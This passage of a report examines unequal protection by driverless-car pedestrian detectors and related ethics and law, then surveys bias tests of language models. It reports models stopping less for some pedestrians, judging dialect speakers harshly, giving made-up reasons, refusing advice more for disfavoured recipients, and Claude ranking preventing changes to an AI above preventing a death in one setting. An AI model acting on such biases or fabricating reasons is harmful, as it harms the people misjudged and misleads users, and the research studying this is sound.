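Earlier results were similar. *Comparison of Waymo Rider-Only crash rates by crash type to human benchmarks*, a 2025 journal paper by Waymo researchers, found a statistically significant reduction in pedestrian injury crashes over 56.7 million miles. Independent evidence from IIHS covers crashes in general. *Waymo’s driverless cars crash less often than people* counted 64 crashes serious enough to report to the police in about 50 million driverless miles, a rate 68% below that of human drivers.

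The size of the benefit depends on which crashes researchers count. In the IIHS study, Waymo's crash rate was 35% lower than that of human drivers in San Francisco, compared with 76% lower in Phoenix. Streetsblog USA (2026) suggests that inconsistent standards for which crashes are reportable may explain the difference. Waymo's own figures for crashes with injuries show a larger reduction in San Francisco (90%) than in Phoenix (71%).

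Jang (2026), in *Where ADS Crashes Differ*, found that 52% of driverless crashes involved a car with no passengers, so fewer people could be hurt. The lack of passengers accounted for about 42% of the difference between driverless and human-driven cars in the share of crashes that injured someone. It should matter much less for injuries to pedestrians, who are just as exposed when the car is empty.

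### Missing information about victims

None of these figures shows whether children, darker-skinned people or wheelchair users benefit as much as everyone else. Waymo's public page separates pedestrians from cyclists and motorcyclists but does not divide pedestrians any further.

Waymo's crash counts come from reports that NHTSA requires from every operator of driverless cars. The public files record the type of road user and the severity of the injury, but they apparently have no field for a victim's age, skin tone or disability. Researchers could search the operators' written descriptions for words such as "child" or "wheelchair", but operators leave out a lot. Of 241 crashes in which the structured data recorded an injury, Jang found at least 18 whose descriptions did not mention it, so operators may well omit a victim's age too.

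Databases built from police reports contain more information about victims. NHTSA's national census of fatal crashes records each victim's age, usually adds race from death certificates, and has codes for pedestrians who used a wheelchair or a cane. But it covers only fatal crashes, which are far too rare among driverless cars to allow comparisons between groups. It also does not record skin tone, which is what a camera would respond to. NHTSA could fill much of the gap by adding fields for a victim's approximate age and any mobility aid to the form that operators already complete.

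### How many crashes it would take to find a gap

Even complete records would not yet be enough. Suppose, as an invented example, that 9 of the 93 pedestrians whom human drivers would have injured were children, and that 2 of the 7 whom Waymo's cars did injure were children. The cars would then have reduced the risk by 78% for children and 94% for adults. Both groups would be much safer than with human drivers, but children would make up 29% of the injured instead of 10%.

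Such a result could easily be a coincidence. If each victim had a 10% chance of being a child, at least 2 of 7 would be children about 15% of the time.

The next table gives estimates of how many injury crashes researchers would need to detect that one group of pedestrians is twice as likely as everyone else to be injured each time they encounter a car. The estimates are for an 80% chance of detection at the usual 5% significance level. The last column assumes Waymo's current rate of one pedestrian injury crash per 39 million miles.

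| Group's share of pedestrians encountered | Crashes needed | Miles needed |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | about 70 | 2.7 billion |
| 10% | about 125 | 4.8 billion |
| 1% | about 1,000 | 39 billion |
| 0.2% | about 5,000 | 190 billion |

For a group that makes up a tenth of pedestrians, Waymo's cars would have to drive about 18 times as far as they have so far. For a group that makes up one in 500 pedestrians, they would have to drive almost 222 billion miles, the distance human drivers covered in the IIHS comparison. These distances will grow if the cars become safer.

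Researchers would also need to know each group's share of the pedestrians the cars encounter. If children made up 29% of victims and 29% of the pedestrians Waymo's cars encountered, they would face no extra risk per encounter. Only the operators have the sensor records needed to estimate these shares.

Operators could use the same records to find a gap faster. A car passes thousands of pedestrians for every one it hits, and the operator could check how far away the car was when it first detected each pedestrian and whether it had to brake hard. A consistent difference between children and adults would show up in these measurements long before it appeared in injury counts. Outsiders can't make this comparison unless operators publish the results.

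### Bias in human drivers' yielding

Human drivers also treat pedestrians unequally. In a 2015 field experiment in Portland, Oregon, Goddard, Kahn and Adkins had three Black men and three white men, dressed alike, try to cross at a marked crosswalk. The Black men waited 32% longer than the white men for drivers to yield. *LLM-Driven Autonomous Vehicles Can Inherit Human Driver Biases in Pedestrian Yielding* (Yoldas, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) cites this result as evidence of bias among American drivers. The exact percentage is uncertain because the experiment involved only six men at one location.

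The experiment measured waiting time, not injuries, so the 32% figure is not directly comparable to a gap in miss rates. However, Yoldas and colleagues point out that people kept waiting may grow impatient and take a dangerous chance. The drivers presumably saw both groups of men well enough but responded to them differently, which an eyesight test would not have detected.

A driverless car that yielded to every pedestrian it detected would remove this bias, but it could still detect some people later than others. It could therefore replace one inequality with another while making the street safer for everybody. Testers could check for this by repeating the Portland experiment with robotaxis. They would send adults with lighter and darker skin, and people with and without wheelchairs, to the same crosswalk and time how long they wait. Every attempt to cross would provide a measurement, so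 testers would not have to wait for injuries to occur.

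## What surveys, ethics commissions and laws say about the trade-off

Survey results differ on whether a self-driving car should favour children or ignore age, but neither answer supports protecting children less than adults. Expert commissions in Germany and the European Union have also rejected unequal protection, though their rules can conflict when a car detects some people poorly. The law mostly does not require carmakers to check whether their cars detect some groups less well than others.

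### The Moral Machine

The largest survey is the Moral Machine, a website that presents visitors with accidents a self-driving car cannot avoid. In *The Moral Machine experiment*, Awad, Dsouza and colleagues (2018) collected 39.6 million decisions from 233 countries and territories. Each visitor judged 13 scenarios, choosing whether the car should stay on course and kill one group or swerve and kill another. The groups differed in up to nine ways, including the number of people, their age, sex and social status, and whether they were passengers or pedestrians. The team estimated how much each factor affected people's choices while the others varied.

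Visitors most strongly preferred to save humans over animals, more people over fewer, and the young over the old. They were 49 percentage points more likely to spare young characters than elderly ones, so in a choice between the two they spared the young about three times in four.

This figure compares the young with the elderly, whereas audits of detectors compare children with adults of all ages. Visitors were also 15 points more likely to spare a girl than an adult man or woman, which is closer to the comparison in the audits. They spared babies, girls, boys and pregnant women most often. By contrast, the detectors that Li and colleagues audited missed an average of 44% of children and 24% of adults.

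Visitors who took the survey only weakly preferred sparing pedestrians over passengers. The survey therefore offers little support for a high detection threshold, which protects passengers from needless braking but increases the risk to pedestrians.

The World Economic Forum (2018) reported that the preference for the young was weaker in an "eastern" cluster of countries, which includes many in Asia. About 490,000 visitors answered questions about themselves, and none of the nine preferences reversed when these visitors were grouped by age, sex, education, income, politics or religion. But these visitors chose to visit the website, so even a sample this large may not represent the public.

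### When people can choose equality

The Moral Machine did not let participants choose to treat both groups equally. Bigman and Gray (2020), in *Life and death decisions of autonomous vehicles*, tested whether this had produced the apparent preference for inequality. They asked 2,352 people in the United States and Britain about general policy, for example whether cars should kill elderly people to save children. A randomly chosen half had to favour one group, while the rest could also answer that the car should treat both groups equally.

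Participants who had to choose whom to save gave much the same answers as visitors to the Moral Machine, but most people chose equal treatment when it was an option. About 80% wanted cars to treat the lives of children and elderly people equally, and 97.9% wanted the same for men and women, although 87.7% of those who had to choose between men and women saved women.

The Moral Machine team replied to Bigman and Gray that the wording had made equality more attractive, because the equality option was the only one of the three answers without the word "kill". The team suggested that this option could also be described as killing children and elderly people indiscriminately. In a second study, Bigman and Gray had used more neutral wording, and support for equality was 16 to 27 points lower on half of the questions, though it still reached 92.6% for gender.

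The team also had unpublished data from 585,531 visitors who had set a slider for each factor after finishing the scenarios. They could have put the age slider in the middle to give young and old equal weight, but most favoured the young. This is evidence that the preference for children does not depend entirely on forced choices. It is weaker than it looks, because each slider started at an estimate of the visitor's preference from the earlier answers, and that starting position may have influenced where the visitor left it.

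### Ignoring age does not ensure equal protection

Bigman and Gray suggest that a car can value lives equally by ignoring or failing to detect features such as age. This would work for choices between people the car detects equally well, but it does not prevent unequal detection errors. In the earlier example, the car applied a threshold of 0.1 to every box without any information about age, and it missed 2% of adults and 20% of children.

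"Treat equally" can mean applying the same rule to everyone or giving everyone the same protection. Participants in both surveys did not have to choose between these meanings, because the surveys described cars that identified the people in front of them without error. They also did not have to weigh equal protection against its drawbacks, such as more needless braking.

In a representative survey in Germany, Krügel and Uhl asked people how an automated car should move in everyday traffic, where each manoeuvre changes the risk to different road users. Participants were willing to accept some risk to themselves to benefit others. This suggests that passengers might tolerate some extra braking to protect pedestrians, but the survey did not cover cars that detect some pedestrians less reliably than others.

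A survey could directly ask people to choose, for example, between two cars that miss equally few adults, one of which detects 20 more children in every 100 but brakes needlessly 380 more times. Repeating the question with different numbers of stops would show roughly how many needless stops people accept to avoid missing one pedestrian, and whether they accept more when the pedestrian is a child.

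### The German rule against distinguishing people

The German transport ministry's Ethics Commission on Automated and Connected Driving (2017) published 20 rules. For unavoidable accidents, Rule 9 bans "any distinction based on personal features (age, gender, physical or mental constitution)". It also forbids offsetting victims against one another, but allows that general programming to reduce the number of injuries may be justifiable.

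Awad and colleagues point out that Rule 9 clashes with the public preference for sparing children. They warn of a strong backlash if a car sacrifices children, though they do not argue that governments must follow public opinion. In August 2017, the German government adopted an action plan to implement the commission's rules, according to Bird & Bird's *German Government to adopt ethical rules for automated driving*. Germany's 2021 law on autonomous driving forbids cars to weigh lives by personal characteristics when some risk to life is unavoidable, and the EU's 2022 rules for approving fully automated vehicles contain a similar ban.

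A detector that misses children more often than adults does not break Rule 9, because it does not select children as victims and most of its errors happen before an accident becomes unavoidable. But it is hard to reconcile with the commission's reason for allowing programming that minimises the number of victims. The commission considered such programming acceptable if it "reduced the risk to every single road user in equal measure". It compared this to compulsory vaccination, where nobody knows beforehand who will suffer a rare side effect, so everyone has reason to accept the programme.

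A detection gap between groups weakens that comparison. If a car is known to fail to detect children more often than adults, parents can tell in advance that their children will bear more of the remaining risk. Children may still benefit from the car, but not to the same extent as adults.

The commission did not define "equal measure". Suppose that, over equal numbers of crossings by adults and children, human drivers injure 10 adults and 20 children, and automated cars injure 5 adults and 10 children. The automated cars halve the risk for both groups, but children are still twice as likely as adults to be injured. A developer could claim that the equal percentage reductions meet the standard, but a parent could reasonably disagree because the remaining risks are unequal.

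Other rules from the commission apply more directly to detection. Under Rule 5, cars should be designed to drive defensively and pose as little risk as possible to vulnerable road users, using every technical option from better sensors to limits on where the cars operate. Rule 11 obliges manufacturers to keep monitoring the systems they have delivered and to improve them where possible and reasonable. A manufacturer that followed both rules would have to look for detection gaps like the one between children and adults, although neither rule mentions error rates.

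### The European advice to reduce inequalities

Three years later, an expert group advising the European Commission went further. Its report, *Ethics of Connected and Automated Vehicles* (Bonnefon, Černy and colleagues, 2020), recommends that researchers compare each group's share of road harm with its share of the time people spend on the roads. If cyclists accounted for 4% of that time and 12% of deaths, for example, their ratio would be 3. Governments could then require manufacturers to show how their cars would reduce that ratio.

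The cars might slow down for cyclists or give them more space, even if other road users got less. The group also mentions wheelchair users, people with impaired vision, and young children, whose movements are hard to predict. It sees this as correcting an inequality that partly results from how people drive today, not as valuing a cyclist's safety more highly than anyone else's.

The group adds that the total harm to any other category of road user must not rise above its current level. This limit can still allow a change that shifts risk from one category to another. In an earlier example, a change to the detector made it miss 8 fewer children but 19 more adults. That change would pass if automated cars had otherwise made adults much safer than they are today, because adults would lose only part of that gain.

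Recommendation 12 calls for independent bodies to audit the algorithms in automated vehicles systematically, and for data that represent all road users as broadly as possible. The group warns that biased data and the limits of sensors are likely to reproduce existing biases, for instance against women, children or people with darker skin. Manufacturers are not required to follow the group's recommendations.

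### When the two positions conflict

Suppose a car must pass between a child on the kerb and an adult cyclist. Its developers know that the detector often loses track of children, so they programmed the planner to give any child an extra half metre. The cyclist therefore gets half a metre less. If both then move into the car's path and the car can avoid only one of them, its position may determine which one it hits.

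Under Rule 9, the car may not choose between them by age at that moment, but it already chose its position by age a few seconds earlier, as the European advice would allow. Bonnefon and colleagues recognise that it is hard to say exactly when ordinary risk management becomes a dilemma, and they propose judging the whole sequence of events. Under their proposal, the outcome is acceptable by default if the car distributed risk fairly throughout and no reasonable earlier action would have prevented the dilemma.

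The two positions are compatible if Rule 9 forbids only ranking people's lives. A car can give a child more room because its predictions of the child's movements are less certain, without treating the child's life as worth more. The German commission's demand for special care around vulnerable road users supports this reading. If engineers apply Rule 9 too broadly, they may remove age from the software altogether and leave a gap in detection that they could have compensated for.

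The European advice also has a practical problem, because the group would allow extra protection only for people whom the car can detect "accurately and reliably". The people whom the detector misses most often are the least likely to meet this condition, and the planner cannot give extra room to a child who is missing from its list of objects.

Developers can get around this by protecting people without first identifying them. A car can drive more slowly past every school, or ease off the accelerator for any unclear object near the kerb, whatever its size. Neither measure distinguishes between people, so both comply with Rule 9. Both help children most because the detector is most likely to miss them.

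### What the law requires

Ethical advice does not settle whether a developer must measure a gap between groups, disclose it or justify it. The table shows what three sets of rules require.

| Rules | Measure the gap? | Publish it? | Justify it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, high-risk systems in general | Yes, where bias is likely to affect safety or rights, from December 2027 or August 2028 | To customers and authorities, not to the public | Developers must act against harmful bias, but there is no maximum gap |
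| EU AI Act, cars | No direct duty | No | No |
| UK Automated Vehicles Act | Not under the Act itself | No | Only if the safety principles or the regulator require it |
| UN rules on automated driving | No explicit duty | No | Only as part of a general case that the system is safe |

The American braking standard does not ask for error rates by group either.

### The EU AI Act and its exception for cars

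The European Union's AI Act places its main duties on "high-risk" systems, such as those that decide about jobs or serve as safety components in certain products. The data used to train and test these systems must have suitable statistical properties, including for the groups of people on whom the system is meant to be used, according to the law firm CMS. An amending law, *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), restates in its preamble that developers must have practices to detect, prevent and correct biases likely to affect health and safety. A pedestrian detector that misses children more often than adults would plausibly have such a bias.

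Developers must also report what they find to deployers, the organisations that use their systems. According to Secure Privacy, a company that sells compliance software, the instructions for a high-risk system must give its performance for specific groups where applicable. The European Union's *Recital 72* says these instructions are for deployers, and the provision gives pedestrians no right to see them.

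These duties do not apply yet. The amending law, the European Union's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), took effect on 27 July 2026. It postponed the duties until 2 December 2027 for systems the Act lists by use, such as those for hiring, and until 2 August 2028 for safety components in products.

Even then, most of these requirements will not apply directly to cars. The Act lists products in two sections, and motor vehicles are in Section B. Only a few articles apply to high-risk systems in Section B products, and the articles on data and instructions do not. Instead, the European Commission must take the Act's requirements into account when it writes new technical rules for vehicles. It could use this power to require miss rates by age, but it has no deadline for doing so.

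Lawmakers could have gone further, as they did for machinery such as mobile robots in factories. The 2026 amendments moved machinery to Section B too, but they oblige the Commission to write rules for it that reflect the Act's requirements and apply by 2 August 2028. Robots that must avoid workers may therefore have to be checked for bias before cars are.

The exception may also make some gaps harder to measure. European data protection law restricts the use of sensitive data, such as information about ethnicity or health. A new Article 4a lets developers use such data to find and correct bias if other data will not do, provided that they protect the data and delete them afterwards. But Article 4a is not among the articles that apply to Section B products, so on a literal reading carmakers cannot rely on it and need another legal basis to record which pedestrians in their images have dark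 skin or use a wheelchair. Age is not sensitive data, so this obstacle is no excuse for not comparing children with adults.

### British and UN rules

Britain's Automated Vehicles Act 2024 requires ministers to write a statement of safety principles. The principles must aim to make automated vehicles at least as safe as careful and competent human drivers, and to make roads safer overall. The Act does not require either aim to be met for every group, so a fleet could satisfy both on average while protecting adults much better than children.

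The principles could fill this gap by setting a standard for each group. In June 2025 the government asked for evidence on what they should contain, and at that time it planned to bring the full system into force in the second half of 2027. Ministers also have a general legal duty to consider equality between people of different ages and races, and between disabled and non-disabled people. That duty applies to public bodies and does not require manufacturers to measure anything.

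Once the system is running, ministers must publish yearly reports on how well authorised vehicles meet the principles. If the principles mention unequal detection, these reports could become the first official source of figures on it. The Act also makes it an offence for companies to withhold certain safety information from the regulator. This gives companies a reason to disclose a known gap in detection if the regulator asks, but less reason to look for one.

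Many countries use UN rules to approve vehicles. UN Regulation No. 157, adopted in 2020, covers cars that keep their lane by themselves on motorways and similar roads. Although these roads are closed to pedestrians, the regulation requires a car to avoid a person who crosses in front of it in plain view. Like the American braking standard, it sets a test that a car must pass but does not require measuring how often the car fails to detect different groups of people.

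The UN's vehicle forum has since worked on broader rules for automated driving. Under these rules, authorities examine a safety case, which is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that the system poses no unreasonable risk. An authority could reject a safety case that gave only an average miss rate for pedestrians. But the rules do not appear to require separate results by age, skin tone or disability, so much depends on whether each authority asks for them.

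### Disabled people and the London trials

Disabled campaigners raised this problem as driverless taxis arrived in London. Giles (2026) reports in *'Driverless cars don't see disabled people as people'* that Uber put 15 autonomous vehicles into service on 3 September 2026, each with a safety driver. The artist and programmer Joseph Wilk told Giles that the software often mistakes wheelchairs for bicycles. Rua-Mae Williams, who studies technology and disability at Purdue University, also questioned how well the cars would recognise wheelchairs on the road.

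Neither gives an error rate, and the main image audits do not include wheelchair users, so it is unclear how often software mistakes a wheelchair user for a cyclist. The mistake could be dangerous even if the car detects the person, because the software may predict that they will continue along the lane when they are crossing it. The Uber car in Tempe made this kind of prediction about Elaine Herzberg shortly before it killed her.

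Not all the campaigners oppose the technology. Rensa Gaunt of the disability rights organisation Inclusion London said that driverless taxis could end the problem of drivers who illegally refuse guide dogs, but she worried that passengers would lose drivers' help with ramps and luggage. The Automated Vehicles Act partly addresses this worry by requiring companies with a permit for a driverless passenger service to report on how they meet the needs of older and disabled passengers. It does not require a similar report on older and disabled people the cars encounter on the street.

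At the start of September, Giles reported that Transport for London had not yet published the guidance that companies must follow to get the new permits. Transport for London could use the guidance to ask each operator how far away its cars detect wheelchair users and how often the cars classify them correctly. Operators could answer by testing their cars with volunteers on a closed track, without waiting for Parliament to change the law.

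## Tests for unequal treatment in general AI models and agents

A car can detect a pedestrian and still treat that person worse than others, as the human drivers in the Portland experiment did. Some researchers want large language models, which are general-purpose AI models that learn from huge amounts of text, to make driving decisions. Their everyday knowledge could help a car in unusual situations, but they may have learned human prejudices along with it. The same models run AI agents, which take actions such as rejecting a job applicant or restricting a user's account.

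### Language models as drivers

Yoldas and colleagues built a benchmark called FairYield to test whether a pedestrian's description changes a model's decision to stop. They started with 23,812 driving images, each with one labelled pedestrian. To test language models, they chose 3,346 images of people close to the car who began to cross in the following frames. They used a separate AI model to describe each scene in words. They then removed mentions of gender and discarded scenes whose descriptions already implied that the driver had to stop, leaving 3,157 scenes.

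They then made many copies of each scene and added a different description of the pedestrian to each, such as "female", "Muslim", "elderly" or "wheelchair user". Four language models decided whether the car should stop. This is a paired test, so the added description must cause any difference in the answers. Because these pedestrians were about to cross, a decision not to stop is usually an error, with much the same result as a miss.

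| Model | Description of the pedestrian | Share of scenes in which the model stopped |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen-3 | No gender indicated | 92% |
| Qwen-3 | Female | 61% |
| Qwen-3 | Paralysed | 10% |
| Llama-3.1 | Paralysed | 95% |
| Llama-3.1 | Any other description of disability | 99.6% to 100% |
| Mistral | Female | 98% |
| Mistral | Male | 97% |

Qwen-3's rate for men was between its rates for women and for people of unstated gender. The fourth model, GPT-4o, stopped almost every time. Its significant differences included one between religions of about half a percentage point, or roughly 16 scenes.

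The word "paralysed" may have lowered the rates for a reason other than prejudice. A scene in which a paralysed person is about to walk across the road is contradictory, so a model might predict that the person will not move. But this cannot explain why Qwen-3 also had some of its lowest rates for pedestrians described as nonspeaking or as having ADHD.

Every model except GPT-4o had 7 to 13 billion parameters (the numbers a model learns in training), far fewer than leading models have. Yoldas and colleagues chose this size partly because a car's computer would struggle to run anything bigger. GPT-4o, the only large model, had the smallest problems, but one example is not enough to show that size is the reason.

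A developer could remove personal characteristics from the text before the driving model receives it. This would take some care, because the model that described the scenes mentioned the pedestrian's gender 258 times without being asked.

### Why the image test is weaker

It is hard to photograph the same street twice with only the pedestrian's skin tone changed, so Yoldas and colleagues used another design for models that process images. They first asked each model whether the pedestrian intended to cross and whether the car had to stop for the person to cross safely. If the model answered yes, they asked it separately whether the car should stop and which group the pedestrian belonged to. A model that had answered that stopping was necessary should then answer that the car should stop, whichever group the pedestrian belonged to.

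The models' median stopping rates across groups ranged from 1% to 30%, so even the best model was usually inconsistent. The direction of the differences between groups also varied by model. Qwen-2.5-VL stopped for 7% of people it labelled "fair white" and 0% of those it labelled dark-skinned, while SPHINX stopped for 20% of people it labelled Black and 10% of those it labelled white.

This design compares different photographs, so if a model tends to label people as dark-skinned in dim images and also tends not to stop in dim images, the test will show a gap caused by the lighting. The group labels are the model's own guesses, so they may be wrong, and some groups may contain very few images. Yoldas and colleagues acknowledge that the image test is less robust than the text test. It could not cover GPT-4o because that model refused to guess people's characteristics, which shows that a safeguard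 against profiling can also block a test for discrimination.

### Judging people by their dialect

Agents that handle text often receive no description of the writer, but the writing contains clues. In 2024 Hofmann and colleagues reported that language models described African Americans in positive terms when a prompt mentioned race, yet judged speakers negatively when only their dialect indicated it. According to *Dialect vs Demographics* (2026), this contrast was especially strong in GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, which were then recent models trained with human feedback.

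Later work found the same pattern in newer models. *Large Language Models Reproduce Racial Stereotypes When Used for Text Annotation* (Törnberg, 2026) tested 19 models, including GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4. Törnberg wrote 35 pairs of short texts with the same content, one in Standard American English and one in African American Vernacular English, a dialect with its own consistent grammar. The models answered yes-or-no questions about each text. The table gives the average difference in the share of "yes" answers between the two versions.

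| Judgement | Difference for the African American version |
|---|---|
| Professional tone | −77 points |
| Educated speaker | −69 |
| Hireable | −31 |
| Intelligent | −18 |
| Angry | +15 |
| Toxic | +9 |

Workplace expectations of standard English do not justify judging the writer less intelligent, although an employer might use them to defend the first difference. If a screening agent accepted 80% of applicants who wrote in standard English, a 31-point gap would mean it accepted only 49% of equally qualified applicants who wrote in the dialect.

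Törnberg also tested names, and the hiring result was reversed. All 19 models rated people with typically Black names as slightly more hireable than people with typically white names, by an average of 3 points. He suggests that developers have corrected, and even overcorrected, the form of discrimination that auditors look for most often. An auditor who swapped only the names would have concluded that the models slightly favoured Black applicants.

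The size of the dialect gaps is less certain than their direction. The hiring result rests on 15 pairs of introductions, and Törnberg added the dialect features systematically, so the texts may contain more of them than a real application would. The size may also depend on the format of the task, since *Side-by-side Comparison Amplifies Dialect Bias in Language Models* (2026) found stronger bias when models compared texts directly, as an agent does when it ranks applicants. That study measured which stereotypes models associate with a text but did not test whether the effect changed an actual decision.

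*From a River in Gilead to the Inference Distributions* (Abdullah and Orji, 2026) extended the tests to judgements about housing and to two Nigerian varieties of English. It found bias linked both to race and to the prestige of the variety.

One likely cause, as with pedestrian detectors, is underrepresentation in the training data. *Dialect vs Demographics* cites estimates that African American English makes up 0.007% to 0.18% of the documents in major training datasets, partly because filters remove it disproportionately. The models that score answers during later training also tend to give the dialect lower scores, so adding more text would not be enough without correcting the scoring too.

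### Honest writing flagged as machine-made

Every essay that software wrongly flags as AI-written has a human author, so these false alarms are easy to break down by group, unlike those of a pedestrian detector.

The best-known test, by Liang and colleagues in 2023, covered seven AI-text detectors. *Computational Approaches to Understanding Large Language Model Impact on Writing* (2025) reports that the detectors wrongly flagged more than half of a set of English-test essays by non-native speakers as AI-written, but were almost always right about essays by American eighth-graders. One detector flagged nearly 98% of the non-native essays, according to *Large Language Models and Forensic Linguistics* (2025).

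The researchers then used ChatGPT to change the essays' vocabulary. When the word choices in the non-native essays were made to sound more like a native speaker's, the programs flagged far fewer of them, even though an AI model had now worked on the text. The programs flagged more of the American essays after ChatGPT simplified them. This is good evidence that limited vocabulary caused much of the gap.

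According to *The Misclassification of Autistic Writing as AI-Generated* (2026), the plagiarism-detection company Turnitin replied that it had found a significant gap only in texts under 300 words, which is below its recommended minimum. Users who respect the minimum would then avoid the problem, but Turnitin was evaluating its own product. The same paper examines whether autistic writers face a similar risk, for which earlier evidence was anecdotal. In academic writing, a gap could also come from the subject or the conventions of a discipline. *Style as a Confound* (2026) therefore compares original and edited versions of the same text, which keeps the author and content constant.

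A gap in false alarm rates between groups affects how likely a flag is to be correct in each group. Suppose 1,000 native speakers and 100 non-native speakers submit essays, a tenth of each group used AI, and AI-detection software catches 80% of those who did. The software also flags 2% of honest native speakers and 20% of honest non-native speakers.

| | Flagged correctly | Flagged wrongly | Share of flags that are wrong |
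|---|---|---|---|
| Native speakers | 80 | 18 | 18% |
| Non-native speakers | 8 | 18 | 69% |

The miss rate is 20% in both groups, so an audit like those of pedestrian detectors would find no gap. But a teacher who treated every flag as equally strong evidence would usually be right about native speakers and usually wrong about non-native speakers.

### Guessing a user's age

A company that wants to protect children who use its AI model may have to estimate users' ages from what they write or say. It can then mistake a minor for an adult, which exposes the child to unsuitable material, or mistake an adult for a minor, which restricts the adult or makes them prove their age.

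The braking formula applies here too. For example, a model could estimate each user's probability of being a minor in a group of 10,000 users, 1,000 of whom are minors.

| Treat as a minor above | Minors treated as adults | Adults treated as minors | Implied cost ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 300 | 200 | 1 |
| 0.2 | 100 | 800 | 4 |

Lowering the threshold protects 200 more minors and restricts 600 more adults. A company might reasonably accept this trade-off, especially if adults can easily correct the mistake. But the burden would probably fall unevenly. If the model treats simple language as a sign of youth, adults who are still learning English would have to prove their age more often than other adults.

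In *Three Invisible Failure Modes in Speech-Based Age Estimation for Child Safety*, Stewart, Kraus and Casal (2026) played recordings of children under 13 to three models that accept audio. The models judged the children to be over 13 in 2.5% to 42.5% of responses, and every model that answered judged some children aged 5 to 11 to be over 18. All the speakers were children, so the tests did not measure how often the models mistake older speakers for children.

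Some of the failures began outside the models. A software library corrupted the recordings sent to one model without warning, and the model then estimated that children aged 5 to 10 were in their thirties and forties and gave made-up reasons for its answers. The provider of another model replaced it with a successor that refused nearly every question about age. Stewart and colleagues conclude that auditors should test the whole chain of software.

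Judging people from text is no easier. In *Which Answer Did the Seventeen-Year-Old Write?* (2026), models had to decide whether a text by a 17-year-old was written by someone aged 17, 28 or 45. Claude Fable 5 was right in 33 of 36 trials, GPT-5.6 Sol in 20 of 40 and DeepSeek V4 in 4 of 42. The weaker models seem to have taken formal, cautious phrasing as a sign of an older writer. These counts concern one text by one teenager, so the ranking could differ for another writer, but they show that two current models can give different answers about the same user.

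### Forced choices about whose life to save

These gaps all come from errors or judgements that a model makes while doing a task. Other research asks models directly which outcomes they prefer. *Utility Engineering* (2025), by Mazeika and colleagues, required models to pick one outcome from each of many pairs. The researchers then used all of a model's choices to estimate a utility for each outcome, which is a number for how strongly the model favours it.

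For outcomes that involve a number of lives, they used the curve

U(N) = a × ln(N) + b

where N is the number of lives and a and b depend on the country. Setting the utilities for two countries equal gives an "exchange rate" between their citizens' lives. By this method, GPT-4o would trade about 10 American lives for 1 Japanese life. It also ranked American lives below Chinese lives, and Chinese lives below Pakistani ones.

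The rate is striking partly because the curve is logarithmic. If a is the same for both countries, a rate of 10 means that changing the nationality from American to Japanese raises the utility as much as going from one life to ten. If that difference in utility were half as large, the rate would drop to the square root of 10, or about 3.2. Modest changes in a model's answers can therefore change the exchange rate a lot.

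Khan, Casper and Hadfield-Menell (2025), in *Randomness, Not Representation*, questioned whether GPT-4o had such a preference. They asked it to compare lives in 11 countries, first on a four-point scale that forced it to favour one side and then on a five-point scale with a neutral option. The four-point scale produced a ranking of countries, as in *Utility Engineering*. On the five-point scale, GPT-4o answered "no preference" for every pair.

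Bigman and Gray had made the same objection to the Moral Machine, where most people also chose equal treatment when given that option. It is a strong objection to the claim that GPT-4o would sacrifice ten Americans for one Japanese person, but it does not prove that the model would treat people equally in practice. Developers may have trained it to give the neutral answer when one is available, and an agent that has to allocate the last ambulance has no neutral option.

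The pattern persists in newer models. *Do LLMs Have Desires?*, a forum post about an experiment with seven models, reports that in forced choices, models still rated people from sub-Saharan Africa far above people from Western Europe, and atheists and Muslims far above Christians.

### The same question in a different setting

If a model had a fixed exchange rate between lives, the rate should not depend on what the model is writing. Trhlik, O'Flynn and colleagues (2026) tested this in *LLMs Contain Multitudes* with five models and more than 1.2 million choices. They posed the same questions on their own and as part of writing a news article, a Reddit post, a school essay or a video script.

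The broad order of outcomes barely changed across the five settings, and models consistently ranked saving a life above receiving money, for example. But for the median pair of outcomes, the highest exchange rate in the five settings was 2.47 times the lowest, and 3.68 times for Claude Sonnet 4.6. When Claude was writing a school essay, for six of seven world regions it ranked preventing changes to an AI above preventing one death there. It did so for two regions when writing a video script, and for none in the other three settings.

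In tests of how one model ranked countries, changing the setting altered the results significantly in 37% of comparisons, while rewording the question alone did so in only 10%. This partly supports Mazeika and colleagues, whose results had held up when they rephrased their questions. A factor of 2.5 would also be too small to erase a tenfold preference, although the two studies calculate exchange rates differently. But the results undermine the idea that a single number can describe how a model values lives in every setting.

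### Whether stated preferences predict behaviour

In *When Do LLM Preferences Predict Downstream Behavior?*, a UK AI Security Institute study, Slama, Souly and colleagues (2026) tested whether models act on the preferences they express. They had five leading models rank 72 possible recipients of donations. In separate conversations, they asked the models for advice about where to donate, and later gave them tasks whose success would supposedly earn money for one of the recipients.

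The models' advice closely matched their rankings of recipients, with correlations of 0.94 to 0.98. They also refused more often to give donation advice when the question involved recipients they had ranked low, so two users with equally reasonable requests could receive different amounts of help without knowing why.

When answering reading questions, two models were slightly more accurate if a favoured recipient would benefit, one tended to be less accurate, and two showed no clear difference. In one of the first two, accuracy rose only from 88.9% for the least favoured recipient to 89.5% for the most favoured.

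In *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives*, the study behind the forum post, Zhou and Ackerman (2026) found no effect of models' preferences on the quality of their work in longer writing tasks. They told seven models that a sponsor would fund a certain outcome, such as saving lives in a particular country, if the model's essay or translation won a competition. Other models judged the work without knowing the promised outcome. Work done for an outcome the model had ranked high won 51.2% of the comparisons, which is indistinguishable from chance. Urging the models to try hard produced the better work 76.8% of the time, so the judges could recognise differences in quality.

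These experiments test whether a model works harder for a cause it prefers, but not whether it makes more errors about people it ranks low. The second question is closer to the problem of unequal errors in pedestrian detectors.

Agents that act over many steps have received less testing. Slama and colleagues gave their models web research tasks and hacking challenges, using the five recipients each model preferred most and the five it preferred least. They found no significant differences, but each model made only about 400 attempts at the hacking challenges for each set of recipients. If about half the attempts succeed, a test of that size can reliably detect only differences of roughly 10 percentage points or more, and the effect on reading questions was less than one percentage point. A small bias repeated at each step of a long task could still go unnoticed.

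Results from games are another reason not to rely on questionnaires. *Jointly Modeling Preferences and Imperfect Decision-Making in Large Language Models* (2026) used models' answers to questions to predict what they would do in the last round of a game, where no later moves could complicate the choice. The predictions were most consistently wrong about how much money the models would win for themselves.

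### The costs a model reports and the costs it applies

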